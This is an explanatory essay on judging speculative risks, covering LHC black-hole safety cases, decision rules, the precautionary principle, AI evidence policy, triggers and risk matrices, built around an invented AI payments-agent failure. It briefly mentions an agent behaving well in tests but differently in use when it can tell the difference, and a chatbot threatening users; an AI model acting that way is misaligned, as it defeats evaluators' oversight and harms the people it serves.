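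An older figure had even less support. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying life on Earth had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent looked up the wartime analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. It gave convincing reasons why this would not happen but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the number up.

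### From Hawking radiation to white dwarfs

In 1999 the reviewers based their assurance about black holes on the assumption that space has only three dimensions. In 2001 Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories*, and another team working separately, found that hidden extra dimensions could make gravity much stronger at short distances. In that case the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building, might produce a black hole every second. This cast doubt on the theory behind the 1999 assurance, although nobody had found a mistake in the arithmetic.

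In 2003 a panel appointed by CERN accepted that the LHC might make black holes but said that they would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had predicted this radiation in 1974, but nobody had observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had supported the prediction, wrote with a colleague that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit it. Unruh later said that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

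CERN published a new safety case in 2008. Johnson, a law professor, describes the whole history as a retreat, in which physicists quietly gave up each weakened argument and presented the next with equal confidence. This fairly describes how the assurances changed, but he goes too far in saying that CERN dropped the argument from Hawking radiation. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate. They added arguments that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate, which is what someone worried about a flawed argument should want.

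The simplest of these is about cosmic rays, many of which collide with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and colleagues calculate that over 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> of them have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has been through the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and both it and the Earth have survived.

The physicists themselves pointed out a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any black hole it produced would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. LHC beams collide head-on, so a black hole produced there could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, set out to close the gap by assuming that black holes do not evaporate as Hawking predicted.

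They first considered electric charge. Most black holes from such collisions would start out charged, and the Earth would stop a charged one however fast it was going. A black hole would have to lose its charge to pass through, but the process that removes charge depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. So if black holes do not evaporate, they probably also stay charged, and the Earth's survival counts as evidence after all. The two arguments are better than independent, because if one fails, the other is more likely to hold.

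Giddings and Mangano then supposed that black holes could be both stable and neutral, and calculated how fast one would grow. In these theories gravity returns to normal beyond a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is greater, growth could be faster, but cosmic rays would also have left black holes in white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, and those black holes would have destroyed the white dwarfs. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Their survival rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments overlap and together cover every distance. Where a quantity was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, which was the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the white dwarfs.

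This is a strong case, and Ord and colleagues praised its structure, but they did not think it should settle the question. Pessimistic values protect against uncertain measurements but not against a wrong theory or an algebra mistake. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no argument for a figure that low. A physicist could reply that the danger requires extra dimensions, a failure of Hawking's prediction and an unknown way of losing charge, all at once. That is a respectable reason for a low figure, although it relies on the same physicists' judgement of what is plausible.

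A more powerful collider needs a new safety check. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the check for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy and ruled out stable charged black holes.

### What years of operation add

The Earth's survival since the LHC started up in 2008 is only weak evidence that the risk is very small. An experiment with a 26% chance of disaster every year would still have a 5% chance of running for ten years without one. Ten years without disaster are therefore good evidence against an annual risk that large, but almost no evidence against a risk of one in a million. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes, which is much more evidence of the same kind.

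Some disasters would also be so slow that years without visible harm would not be evidence against them. In the least favourable case that Giddings and Mangano considered, before they used evidence from white dwarfs, a black hole would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

A subtler problem is that nobody would be left to record a failure. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, whether planets usually survive or hardly ever do. RHIC had by then run for five years on a safety case that overlooked this. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the error using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument does not always mean the danger was greater than people thought.

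Johnson says that a collider's years without incident do "nothing to confirm its safety on a continuing basis". This is nearly right if our survival is the only evidence. But physicists can also use the collider's detectors to look for black holes and signs of extra dimensions, and the results bear directly on the assumptions of the safety case.

### Why courts struggle

Opponents of the LHC went to court, and in 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed one of their cases for lack of jurisdiction. When Johnson wrote the following year, no court had ruled on whether the danger was real. He thinks a judge would find it very hard to do so. A US court may hear a request for a temporary halt within ten days. Under one common test, it grants the request if the case raises serious questions and a halt would do much less harm than carrying on. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment,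 so the decision would depend on whether the questions are serious. To decide that, the judge would have to understand a paper that its supporters thought even physicists from other fields might not be able to follow.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, also by Johnson, gives three reasons why the usual reliance on expert calculation fails here. One is that the experts are interested parties. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists use its facilities, and at least four of the five people who wrote its 2008 review worked there. One of them, John Ellis, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he added that the community had a right to see the arguments demonstrated. These interests are a good reason for someone else to check the physics, though they don't make it wrong.

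A full assessment may also need knowledge that the experiment is meant to supply. For example, how fast a black hole would grow depends on the number of dimensions, and the LHC was built partly to look for extra ones.

Finally, a tiny reported probability is far smaller than the chance that the assessment contains an error. In a talk, Mangano once mentioned a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. That figure holds only if the model of the star is right, and the chance that the model is wrong must be vastly greater. Johnson uses error rates from other sciences to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the LHC assessment is in error. He treats this as an upper bound on the risk. It is a very loose one, because the LHC could be harmless even if the assessment is flawed.

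He would have judges examine the experts and the structure of their argument instead of the physics. They would ask what the experts stand to lose, how their organisation treats dissent, and how many judgement calls the argument needs, since a longer chain of reasoning has more steps that bias could affect. They could also compare what experts say about their own work with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, was confident about the LHC but warned that financial experts neglect the chance that their assumptions are wrong. These questions can help a judge decide whether to order an independent review before relying on an argument, though they cannot show whether it is correct.

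### A checklist for claims about AI

To extend the invented payments example, suppose a developer reports a one in 10 million chance that its agents will cause the failure within five years. The expected loss is then $2,000. The central bank thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the developer's argument is flawed, in which case the bank would go back to its own estimate of 1%. The overall probability of failure is then about one in 10,000, and the expected loss is about $2 million.

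The corrected figure is a thousand times the developer's, but it is still well below the 0.3% at which the $30 million fallback pays for itself. The bank would need to put the chance of a flaw at about 30% before the fallback was worth building. It can therefore ask whether its doubts are anywhere near that serious, using questions like these:

1. **What does the number cover?** The developer should name the system, the harm and the period, and explain whether the number is an estimate or an upper limit. If it is a limit, would the risk be acceptable at that limit?
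2. **What does the argument assume?** A developer may assume that an agent which behaves well in tests will behave well in use. This is doubtful if the agent can tell the difference.
3. **What is left if the main argument fails?** Limits on how much money an agent can move would help even if the tests were misleading. A second set of tests by the same team might not.
4. **Who has tried to prove it wrong?** In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommends that one group make the case for safety while another looks for flaws. The second group needs access to the system and freedom to publish.
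5. **Does the argument predict smaller failures correctly?** If the developer expects one misdirected payment in a million and banks find ten, something in the argument is wrong, and nobody had to wait for a disaster to learn it.
6. **Who decided what risk is acceptable, and when?** People with no stake in the release should set the level before they see the result.
7. **Does the argument apply to the current version?** A more capable agent may need a new safety case, as a more powerful collider does.

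## Choosing what to do, and when, on weak evidence

The central bank's best guess for the probability of the hypothetical payments failure is still 1%, with a range from 0.03% to 12%. Suppose contractors raise the price of the manual fallback from $30 million to $50 million. If the agents fail together, the fallback would cut the loss from $20 billion to $10 billion. Whether the bank should order it depends partly on its decision rule.

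### Decision rules on the payments example

The table shows what each choice would cost in two possible futures.

| Choice | Agents never fail together | Agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Build the fallback | $50 million | $10.05 billion |
| Do nothing | $0 | $20 billion |

Most economists would start with expected cost. The fallback saves $10 billion in a failure, so on average it pays for itself if

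*chance of failure × $10 billion > $50 million*,

which means a chance above 0.5%. At 1%, the average saving is $100 million, twice the price. At 12% it is $1.2 billion, and at 0.03% only $3 million. As with the cheaper fallback, the bank's range lies on both sides of the threshold, so two careful analysts can apply the rule correctly and still disagree.

Some decision rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The bank's worst outcome is a loss of $10.05 billion with the fallback and $20 billion without it, so it builds the fallback. Under minimax regret, the bank picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an outcome and the best the bank could have achieved in the same future. Building the fallback leads to a regret of $50 million if the agents never fail, while doing nothing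 leads to a regret of $9.95 billion if they do. The bank therefore builds the fallback under this rule too.

Both answers look sensible at $50 million, but neither depends on how likely the failure is. A bank that followed maximin would pay almost $10 billion for the fallback, even if the chance of failure were one in a billion. A bank that followed minimax regret would pay up to $5 billion, the price at which the two regrets are equal. Although it has not guessed a probability, that is also the most it would pay if it had guessed a very high one, 50%.

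For this reason, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts maximin only under four conditions, according to *Precautionary Principles* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The conditions are that nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, that the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, that the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and that the threats are realistic. The payments example arguably meets the first and last conditions. But the fallback still leaves a possible loss of $10 billion, which is hardly an acceptable minimum, so the case for maximin is weak here.

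Maximin and minimax regret can also lead to different choices. In an example of Hansson's, a lake seems to be dying and nobody is sure why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might be useless, and would harm the animals that drink there. Hansson scores a dead lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is therefore −17 for adding the chemical and −12 for doing nothing, so the choice under maximin is to do nothing. The largest regret is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so the choice under minimax regret is to add it.

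Hansson thinks that maximin gives the properly cautious answer for the lake. But it does badly with payments if there is any chance that the fallback will fail along with the agents. The worst outcome of building the fallback is then a loss of $20.05 billion, so a bank that follows maximin does nothing and saves its $50 million. Minimax regret still leads the bank to build.

The results change again if we add a third option, a ban on payments agents, which would prevent the failure but allow $1 billion in fraud that the agents would have caught.

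| Rule | Fallback or nothing | Fallback, nothing or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, 0.03% chance | Nothing | Nothing |
| Expected cost, 1% chance | Fallback | Fallback |
| Expected cost, 12% chance | Fallback | Ban |
| Maximin | Fallback | Ban |
| Minimax regret | Fallback | Ban |

The ban has a lower expected cost than the fallback only if the chance of failure is above 9.5%. The rules that don't use probabilities lead to a ban however small that chance is. They are therefore safest for choosing between cheap measures, where a mistake costs little.

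Robust decision-making starts from the whole range of estimates instead of a single figure. Analysts test each option in many plausible futures, look for one that does acceptably well in most of them, and then search for the futures in which it does badly. Across the central bank's range, building the fallback is at most $47 million worse on average than doing nothing and can be $1.15 billion better, so a bank that can afford to waste $47 million should build it.

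The search for bad futures is the more useful part. If the chance of failure is 1%, the fallback has to prevent a quarter of the loss to cover its price. A fallback that relied on the same AI model as the agents might prevent none of it, so the bank should find out whether it does before signing the contract. The analysts still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to test. If they leave out the 12% case, or include a 90% one, they may reach a different answer.

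### The precautionary principle

Regulators often ignored early warnings about asbestos and other hazards because nobody had proved that these hazards caused harm, and by the time proof arrived the damage was widespread. The precautionary principle is a response to that history. Most of its many versions include a threat of harm, knowledge that falls short of proof, and a response. In the economist Alan Randall's formulation, if there is evidence stronger than *E* that an activity poses a threat more serious than *T*, the authorities should use a remedy more potent than *R*.

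The two best-known versions fill in those blanks differently. Governments adopted the first at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the second at the Wingspread conference in 1998.

| Part | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Harm to human health or the environment |
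| Knowledge | No full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Response | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on those who want the activity |

Vlek's *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks* classes Rio as a weak version of the precautionary principle and Wingspread as a strong one. Under Rio, a government may decline to act if it has a better reason than uncertainty, such as cost. Under Wingspread, it should act, after an open process that considers all the alternatives, including no action. A central bank can use the same structure for decisions about payments, though neither Rio nor Wingspread is about them.

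Critics say the principle is too vague to use because nobody has defined "serious" or "full scientific certainty". A British parliamentary committee recommended in 2006 that the government stop using the term. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, replies that other legal principles, such as proportionality, are equally incomplete without detailed methods. That is a fair defence of the principle as a starting point, but an official who cites it without specifying *E*, *T* and *R* has not yet given a reason for any particular measure.

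The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more damaging objection. If any possible risk to health, safety or the environment is enough to require regulation, the precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulating creates risks too. Vlek notes that the US government officially presented its 2003 invasion of Iraq as a precaution against weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, and the war killed a great many people.

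Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that most versions of it apply only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Stirling adds that precaution applies to every option, including doing nothing. These replies work against Sunstein's version of the objection, but not against every version philosophers have proposed. Under one rule, a decision-maker rejects any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below a fixed floor. If the floor were a $5 billion loss, the central bank would have to reject the fallback, the ban and doing nothing, because payments could conceivably stop for days under any of them.

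Sunstein thinks weaker versions like Rio have the opposite fault of stating only what everyone already accepts. The history of asbestos suggests otherwise, since people used the lack of proof as an argument against acting. The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to avoid both faults by first setting a safety target, such as payments never stopping for more than a day, and then requiring as little evidence as possible without making the rule forbid its own remedy.

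If an imaginable mechanism were enough to trigger the rule, the rule would also prohibit a manual fallback, because tired staff might conceivably halt payments. Suppose instead that the central bank requires an experiment showing that an error can spread from one bank's agents to another's. The rule then applies to agents if the experiment shows this, and it does not apply to the fallback. Steel would then choose the cheapest remedy that the rule consistently allows.

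Shifting the burden of proof is also less demanding than people claim, because supporters of an activity only have to show that it meets an agreed standard, not that it is perfectly safe. This gives them a reason to collect evidence, whereas a company that may carry on until someone else proves harm has a reason not to look. Banks already hold the records of their own agents' mistakes, so it makes sense to ask them for the evidence, provided someone independent checks it.

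Critics also commonly complain that precaution blocks innovation. Stirling argues that precaution steers innovation, because doubts about one technology help its competitors. His argument is plausible for payments agents, which banks could build on several different models, but less convincing where no good substitute exists.

### When to act

A central bank that has decided on a fallback must still choose when to pay for it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments could change its course fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify intervening. By the time they do, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

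A regulator could tell banks today to build their agents on different models, at little cost, but it wouldn't know whether this matters. In five years it may know, but by then the banks may have dismissed the staff who understood the old software. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before its effects are known. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points to the early internet, where first choices about design and governance shaped later development. The dilemma is only a tendency, though. Network operators brought email spam under control long after it had spread.

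Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later, and the value of doing so can sometimes be calculated. Suppose the chance of the payments failure is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, and a year of research will show which. For simplicity, assume that the fallback works as soon as the banks pay for it. Only 5% of the danger falls in the first year, because the banks are still introducing their agents. If the banks scrap their old software during that year, the cost of a fallback rises to $200 million. Keeping the software for the year costs $5 million.

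| Plan | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Build now | $50 million |
| Wait a year and scrap the old software | $0 |
| Wait a year and keep the old software | $55.5 million |

The last plan is best because the banks can skip the fallback if the chance turns out to be 0.2%. If it turns out to be 1.8%, they can still build the fallback for $50 million and save $171 million on average over the remaining years. In the middle plan, the banks also wait, but they don't pay to keep the $50 million option open. The fallback then costs $200 million, which is more than it would save on average in either case.

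The result depends on when the danger comes. If a fifth of the danger came in the first year, the last plan would be worth $42 million, and the banks should build at once. If the fallback takes years to build, that is another reason to start early.

Collingridge's problem overlaps with the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe for AI, which is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. They differ because even a government that kept full power over AI would face the evidence dilemma.

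The dilemma is much harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in cybersecurity, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on models, laboratory studies and theory. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They treated this uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards, but not to cancel the models' release.

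### How much evidence AI policy needs

Many people who accept that governments must act under uncertainty still disagree about how much evidence a law requires. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had opposed the bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

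That month seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. A statement on Stanford RegLab's website likewise warns that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks. It recommends research, greater transparency and monitoring of AI after release.

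Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a government that waits for evidence may never get it. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about writing down hazards, because a court may later read what they write. Some effects are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions.

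Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, citing tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as examples. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company affiliations that the 2024 paper did not list. As with the physicists at CERN, such ties are a reason to check the argument. The tobacco comparison is limited because researchers already had substantial evidence by 1965 that smoking killed people, and no comparable record exists for a speculative risk.

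Regulators can also receive too much information of the wrong kind. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US rules, discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain influence by supplying large amounts of complex material. It distinguishes commenters who use evidence to promote one policy from those who use it to widen the range of policies under discussion. A central bank that asks only the banks about payments agents will mostly hear from commenters promoting one policy.

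Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule will produce better evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

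They consider the objection that these rules could lead to stricter ones later. They answer that if this happened, it would be because the new information had persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Their claim that unnecessary paperwork does negligible harm is less convincing. A small firm may find an independent assessment expensive, and a registry of models is useless if nobody has time to read it.

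By 2025 the two camps disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help to generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed up research. The California report, which Newsom had requested, accepted as evidence not only observed harms but also modelling, simulations, historical cases and deliberate attempts to break a system.

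The arithmetic from the payments table makes the remaining disagreement easier to handle. A measure pays for itself when the chance of harm exceeds its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. For the fallback, that threshold is 0.5%. The ban costs $1 billion and prevents a $20 billion loss, so it is better than doing nothing only if the chance of harm exceeds 5%. If a $1 million reporting rule would give banks enough warning to avoid a tenth of the loss, its threshold would be only 0.05%.

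Bommasani and colleagues are therefore right to ask for stronger evidence before a ban, and Casper and colleagues are right that the same standard makes no sense for a reporting rule. But a rule's cost is a better guide to how much evidence it needs than whether it is substantive or procedural. For example, a nightly limit on how much money an agent can move is a substantive rule, but it may cost less than a yearly audit, which is procedural.

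Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy and would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. (Narayanan also signed the 2024 paper.) In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a main goal, and that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligent AI would backfire if AI develops like earlier technologies. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their four groups of measures: protecting democratic institutions, building the capacity for defence, taking steps that help however AI develops, and steps that assume people stay in control of it.

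The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* contrasts resilience, which spreads defences across society, with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. It argues against nonproliferation because that approach depends on a single chokepoint. According to the essay, governments neglect resilience because it takes competent everyday policymaking in many places, and a restriction on a few AI companies is easier to justify. Downes, a commentator on the essay, agrees that the number of people who would have to act is a problem, though not the only one.

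Resilience also takes time to build, so the dispute partly depends on the speed of change. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and expects a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, although unevenly. That gives the AI Futures Project's view some support, but using a chatbot is a much smaller step than giving software control of a bank's payments.

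Resilience is a good main strategy in the payments example, because the harm lasts for days and the economy can recover. It helps little against a harm that nobody could recover from, so the main strategy there has to be prevention.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

There are several cheaper options between a ban and doing nothing, and each tends to fail in a different way. One is to choose measures that are useful in many futures. In the invented example used earlier, there was a 0.5% chance that criminals would seize control of the agents and stop payments, and a 0.3% chance that a data centre failure would stop them. Together these come to about 0.8%, above the 0.5% at which the fallback pays for itself. If the fallback halves these losses too, it is worth building even if the agents never fail together by accident.

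A bank can easily lose this advantage, for instance by running the fallback in the same data centre as the system it backs up. Officials may also describe a project they favour as useful even if the speculative danger never occurs, to avoid comparing it with alternatives. If the project's other uses do not cover its cost, reducing the speculative danger has to justify the remainder, and someone should state how large that remainder is.

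Preparedness is based on the assumption that some incidents will happen whatever anyone does. Van den Berg describes an organisation that imagines losing the internet at its headquarters. Its staff ask whether the entry gates will open, whether the phones will work and who has authority to decide. They then install manual overrides, buy satellite phones and practise. The real crisis rarely matches the rehearsal, but the preparations can still help. Gates that open by hand, for example, are just as useful in a fire.

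A bank could spend one morning a year processing payments without its agents to check whether anyone still knows how. Preparedness plans tend to decay because people leave and managers cancel exercises that disrupt business. A plan that nobody has rehearsed since the staff changed may be worse than none if the bank takes more risks because of it.

Security by design means building safer systems to prevent incidents. Its principles date from 1975, when the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, among other things, keeping designs simple and giving each program only the permissions it needs. For example, a payments agent might be able to move money between approved accounts but not approve new ones. Van den Berg gives the usual reasons why firms neglect such principles: testing is slow and expensive, competitors release products quickly, and software is complicated. She replies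 that secure products can attract buyers and that developers can divide large programs into small, understandable parts.

The reply about small parts is less persuasive for AI models, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line and developers don't understand their inner workings well. In addition, a design that is safe for one bank may be dangerous for the country. An agent that refuses any transfer it flags as suspicious protects its own bank from fraud, but if the same faulty update causes every bank's agent to refuse transfers, payments stop.

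Research can reduce the uncertainty directly, for example by testing whether agents built on the same model fail together. Randall would combine research with protection by choosing remedies that also produce evidence. A regulator might let one bank use agents only for small payments, with staff ready to take over and every error recorded. But a small trial cannot show how five banks' agents affect one another, and more research will always be needed. The central bank should therefore set a deadline before the study starts and announce which results would lead it to act.

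An expiry date ends a rule on a set day unless someone renews it. It is meant for measures that outlive their purpose, as the lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men did. Legislators can defeat it by renewing every rule without review, and companies can by waiting for the date. The rule may also lapse just as the danger grows. An expiry date suits a burdensome restriction better than an undemanding safeguard against irreversible harm. Such a safeguard should continue until someone decides to end it.

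People who set triggers agree in advance on what they will do if they observe something specific. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends that public bodies use triggers and hold reviews every three or six months. Under his proposal, if a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears, stricter access controls, independent review or suspension follow automatically. He wants rules that work whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up, but he has not tested his framework in practice. Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these contain similar commitments. Most of the commitments are voluntary, so a company can usually change a trigger it is close to reaching.

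### A trigger for the payments failure

A usable trigger has to name the observation, the person who must act, the action and the deadline. The figures in this one are invented:

> Each bank reports monthly what share of its payments AI agents approve without a person checking, and which model the agents use. If agents built on one model approve more than 20% of the country's payments by value for two months in a row, the central bank's head of payments must, within ten working days, order the five largest banks to build the manual fallback. If that share reaches 60% before the fallback has carried half of a normal day's payments in a test, the central bank must forbid any further increase. The governor may delay an order once, for up to 30 days, and must publish the reasons. The central bank reviews the rule every year.

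The trigger depends on how widely banks use agents because that is the only step towards the failure that anyone can observe safely. The original 1% estimate included a 50% chance that agents would come to control payments at the main banks. Once they do, the estimate doubles to 2%, four times the 0.5% at which the fallback pays for itself. A trigger based on failures spreading between banks would be more direct, but it might not be met until the disaster was under way.

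The 20% figure comes from working backwards. Suppose a national stoppage becomes possible at a share of 60%, the share rises by one percentage point a month, and the banks need three years to build the fallback. With two more months to confirm the reading, the share would rise by 38 points before the fallback was ready, so the order has to go out by the time the share reaches about 22%. If adoption is twice as fast, even 20% is too late, and the central bank will have to rely on the limit at 60%. Bommasani and colleagues recommend in the California report that governments be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its threshold, which would help if the share of payments turned out to be a poor guide to the danger.

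Banks could also avoid this trigger while technically complying with it. They might pay someone to click "approve" on thousands of payments an hour and report that a person had checked them. They might also divide their agents between two models that share a weakness, so that neither reaches 20%. The central bank should inspect a sample of the human checks and count two models as one if tests show that they make the same mistakes.

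## Fitting the danger into registers, standards and law

A central bank that has set a trigger for the hypothetical payments failure still has to record the danger in its existing systems. These usually include a risk register, which lists each risk with a rating, an owner and a response. Someone has to enter a likelihood, but nobody has a reliable figure for a speculative risk. People who write technical standards, company policies and laws have a similar problem, because they must decide which dangers count before any of them has caused harm.

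### What a risk matrix hides

Most registers use a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. An assessor places each risk in a band on each scale, and the cell where the bands meet determines its priority. The method is quick, and people with no statistical training can use it.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) identifies four defects. A typical matrix can correctly and clearly rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%, and it can give very different risks the same rating. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. The ratings are a poor basis for dividing up a budget. Users also have to interpret the bands themselves, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

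The ranking error is easiest to see in a matrix with only two bands on each side. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 is high, and a risk with one high score and one low score is "medium". Suppose also that worse events are rarer, so that

*frequency = 0.75 − severity*.

An event with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 has a risk of 0.09, the product of the two, and the matrix rates it medium. An event with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has a higher risk, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because neither score is above 0.5. If frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, as it does for these two events, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a manager who followed the ratings would do worse than one who chose at random.

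Real hazards often follow a similar pattern, because people work hardest to prevent the worst events. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were indeed rarer. The "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix ranked none of the real infections in the wrong order. They produced a wrong ranking only after adding hypothetical infections to fill a gap in the data. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions, not drive them, which seems right for hazards with records as good as these.

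Readers can also misunderstand a matrix that an assessor has filled in correctly. The UK government's likelihood bands rise by a factor of about five at each step, but their labels run from 1 to 5. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix did not always work better than a short written description. People understood the matrix better when its labels rose as steeply as the risks (1, 5, 25 and so on).

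### The payments failure on the UK's scale

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Assessors estimate the chance of an accident over five years, the same period as in the payments example. The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains, all the risks are relatively unlikely.

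| Band | Chance in five years | Expected loss at $20 billion | Payments estimates in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below $40 million | Lowest figure, 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | $40 million to $200 million | Median, 0.6% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | $200 million to $1 billion | Mean, 1.1% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | $1 billion to $5 billion | Highest figure, 12% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above $5 billion | None |

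The range from 0.03% to 12% spans four of the five bands, and the best guess of 1% is on the boundary between two of them. Even the narrower range of 0.1% to 4%, which assumes that the assessor's errors are unrelated, spans three.

The choice of likelihood band greatly affects how serious the danger looks. If the government rated the impact of a national payments stoppage as catastrophic, a likelihood of 12% would put it in the same cell as a pandemic caused by an unknown disease, one of the most serious risks in the register, while 0.03% would put it three rows lower.

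Some organisations multiply the two band numbers to get a score. The payments failure would then score 5 at the bottom of its range and 20 at the top, a fourfold difference, although the expected losses differ by a factor of 400. The bands are also too wide for the bank's decision. The 0.5% threshold for the $50 million fallback is inside band 2. The fallback would save $20 million on average at the bottom of that band and $100 million at the top, so the bank cannot decide whether to build it from the band alone.

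The register's assessors estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years instead of five, because threats change quickly. If criminals have a 0.5% chance of stopping payments over five years, they have about a 0.2% chance over two, assuming a steady rate. The same stoppage could therefore fall into a lower likelihood band just because someone caused it deliberately.

Assessors also rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, records help assessors decide what is extreme. For payments agents, an assessor who includes a four-day stoppage but excludes a four-week one has already judged how likely each is, and the register does not show that judgement.

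These problems are a reason to write more in the register, not to leave the danger out. An entry for the invented example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Payments stop nationally for several days, from any cause, including a fault shared by banks' AI agents |
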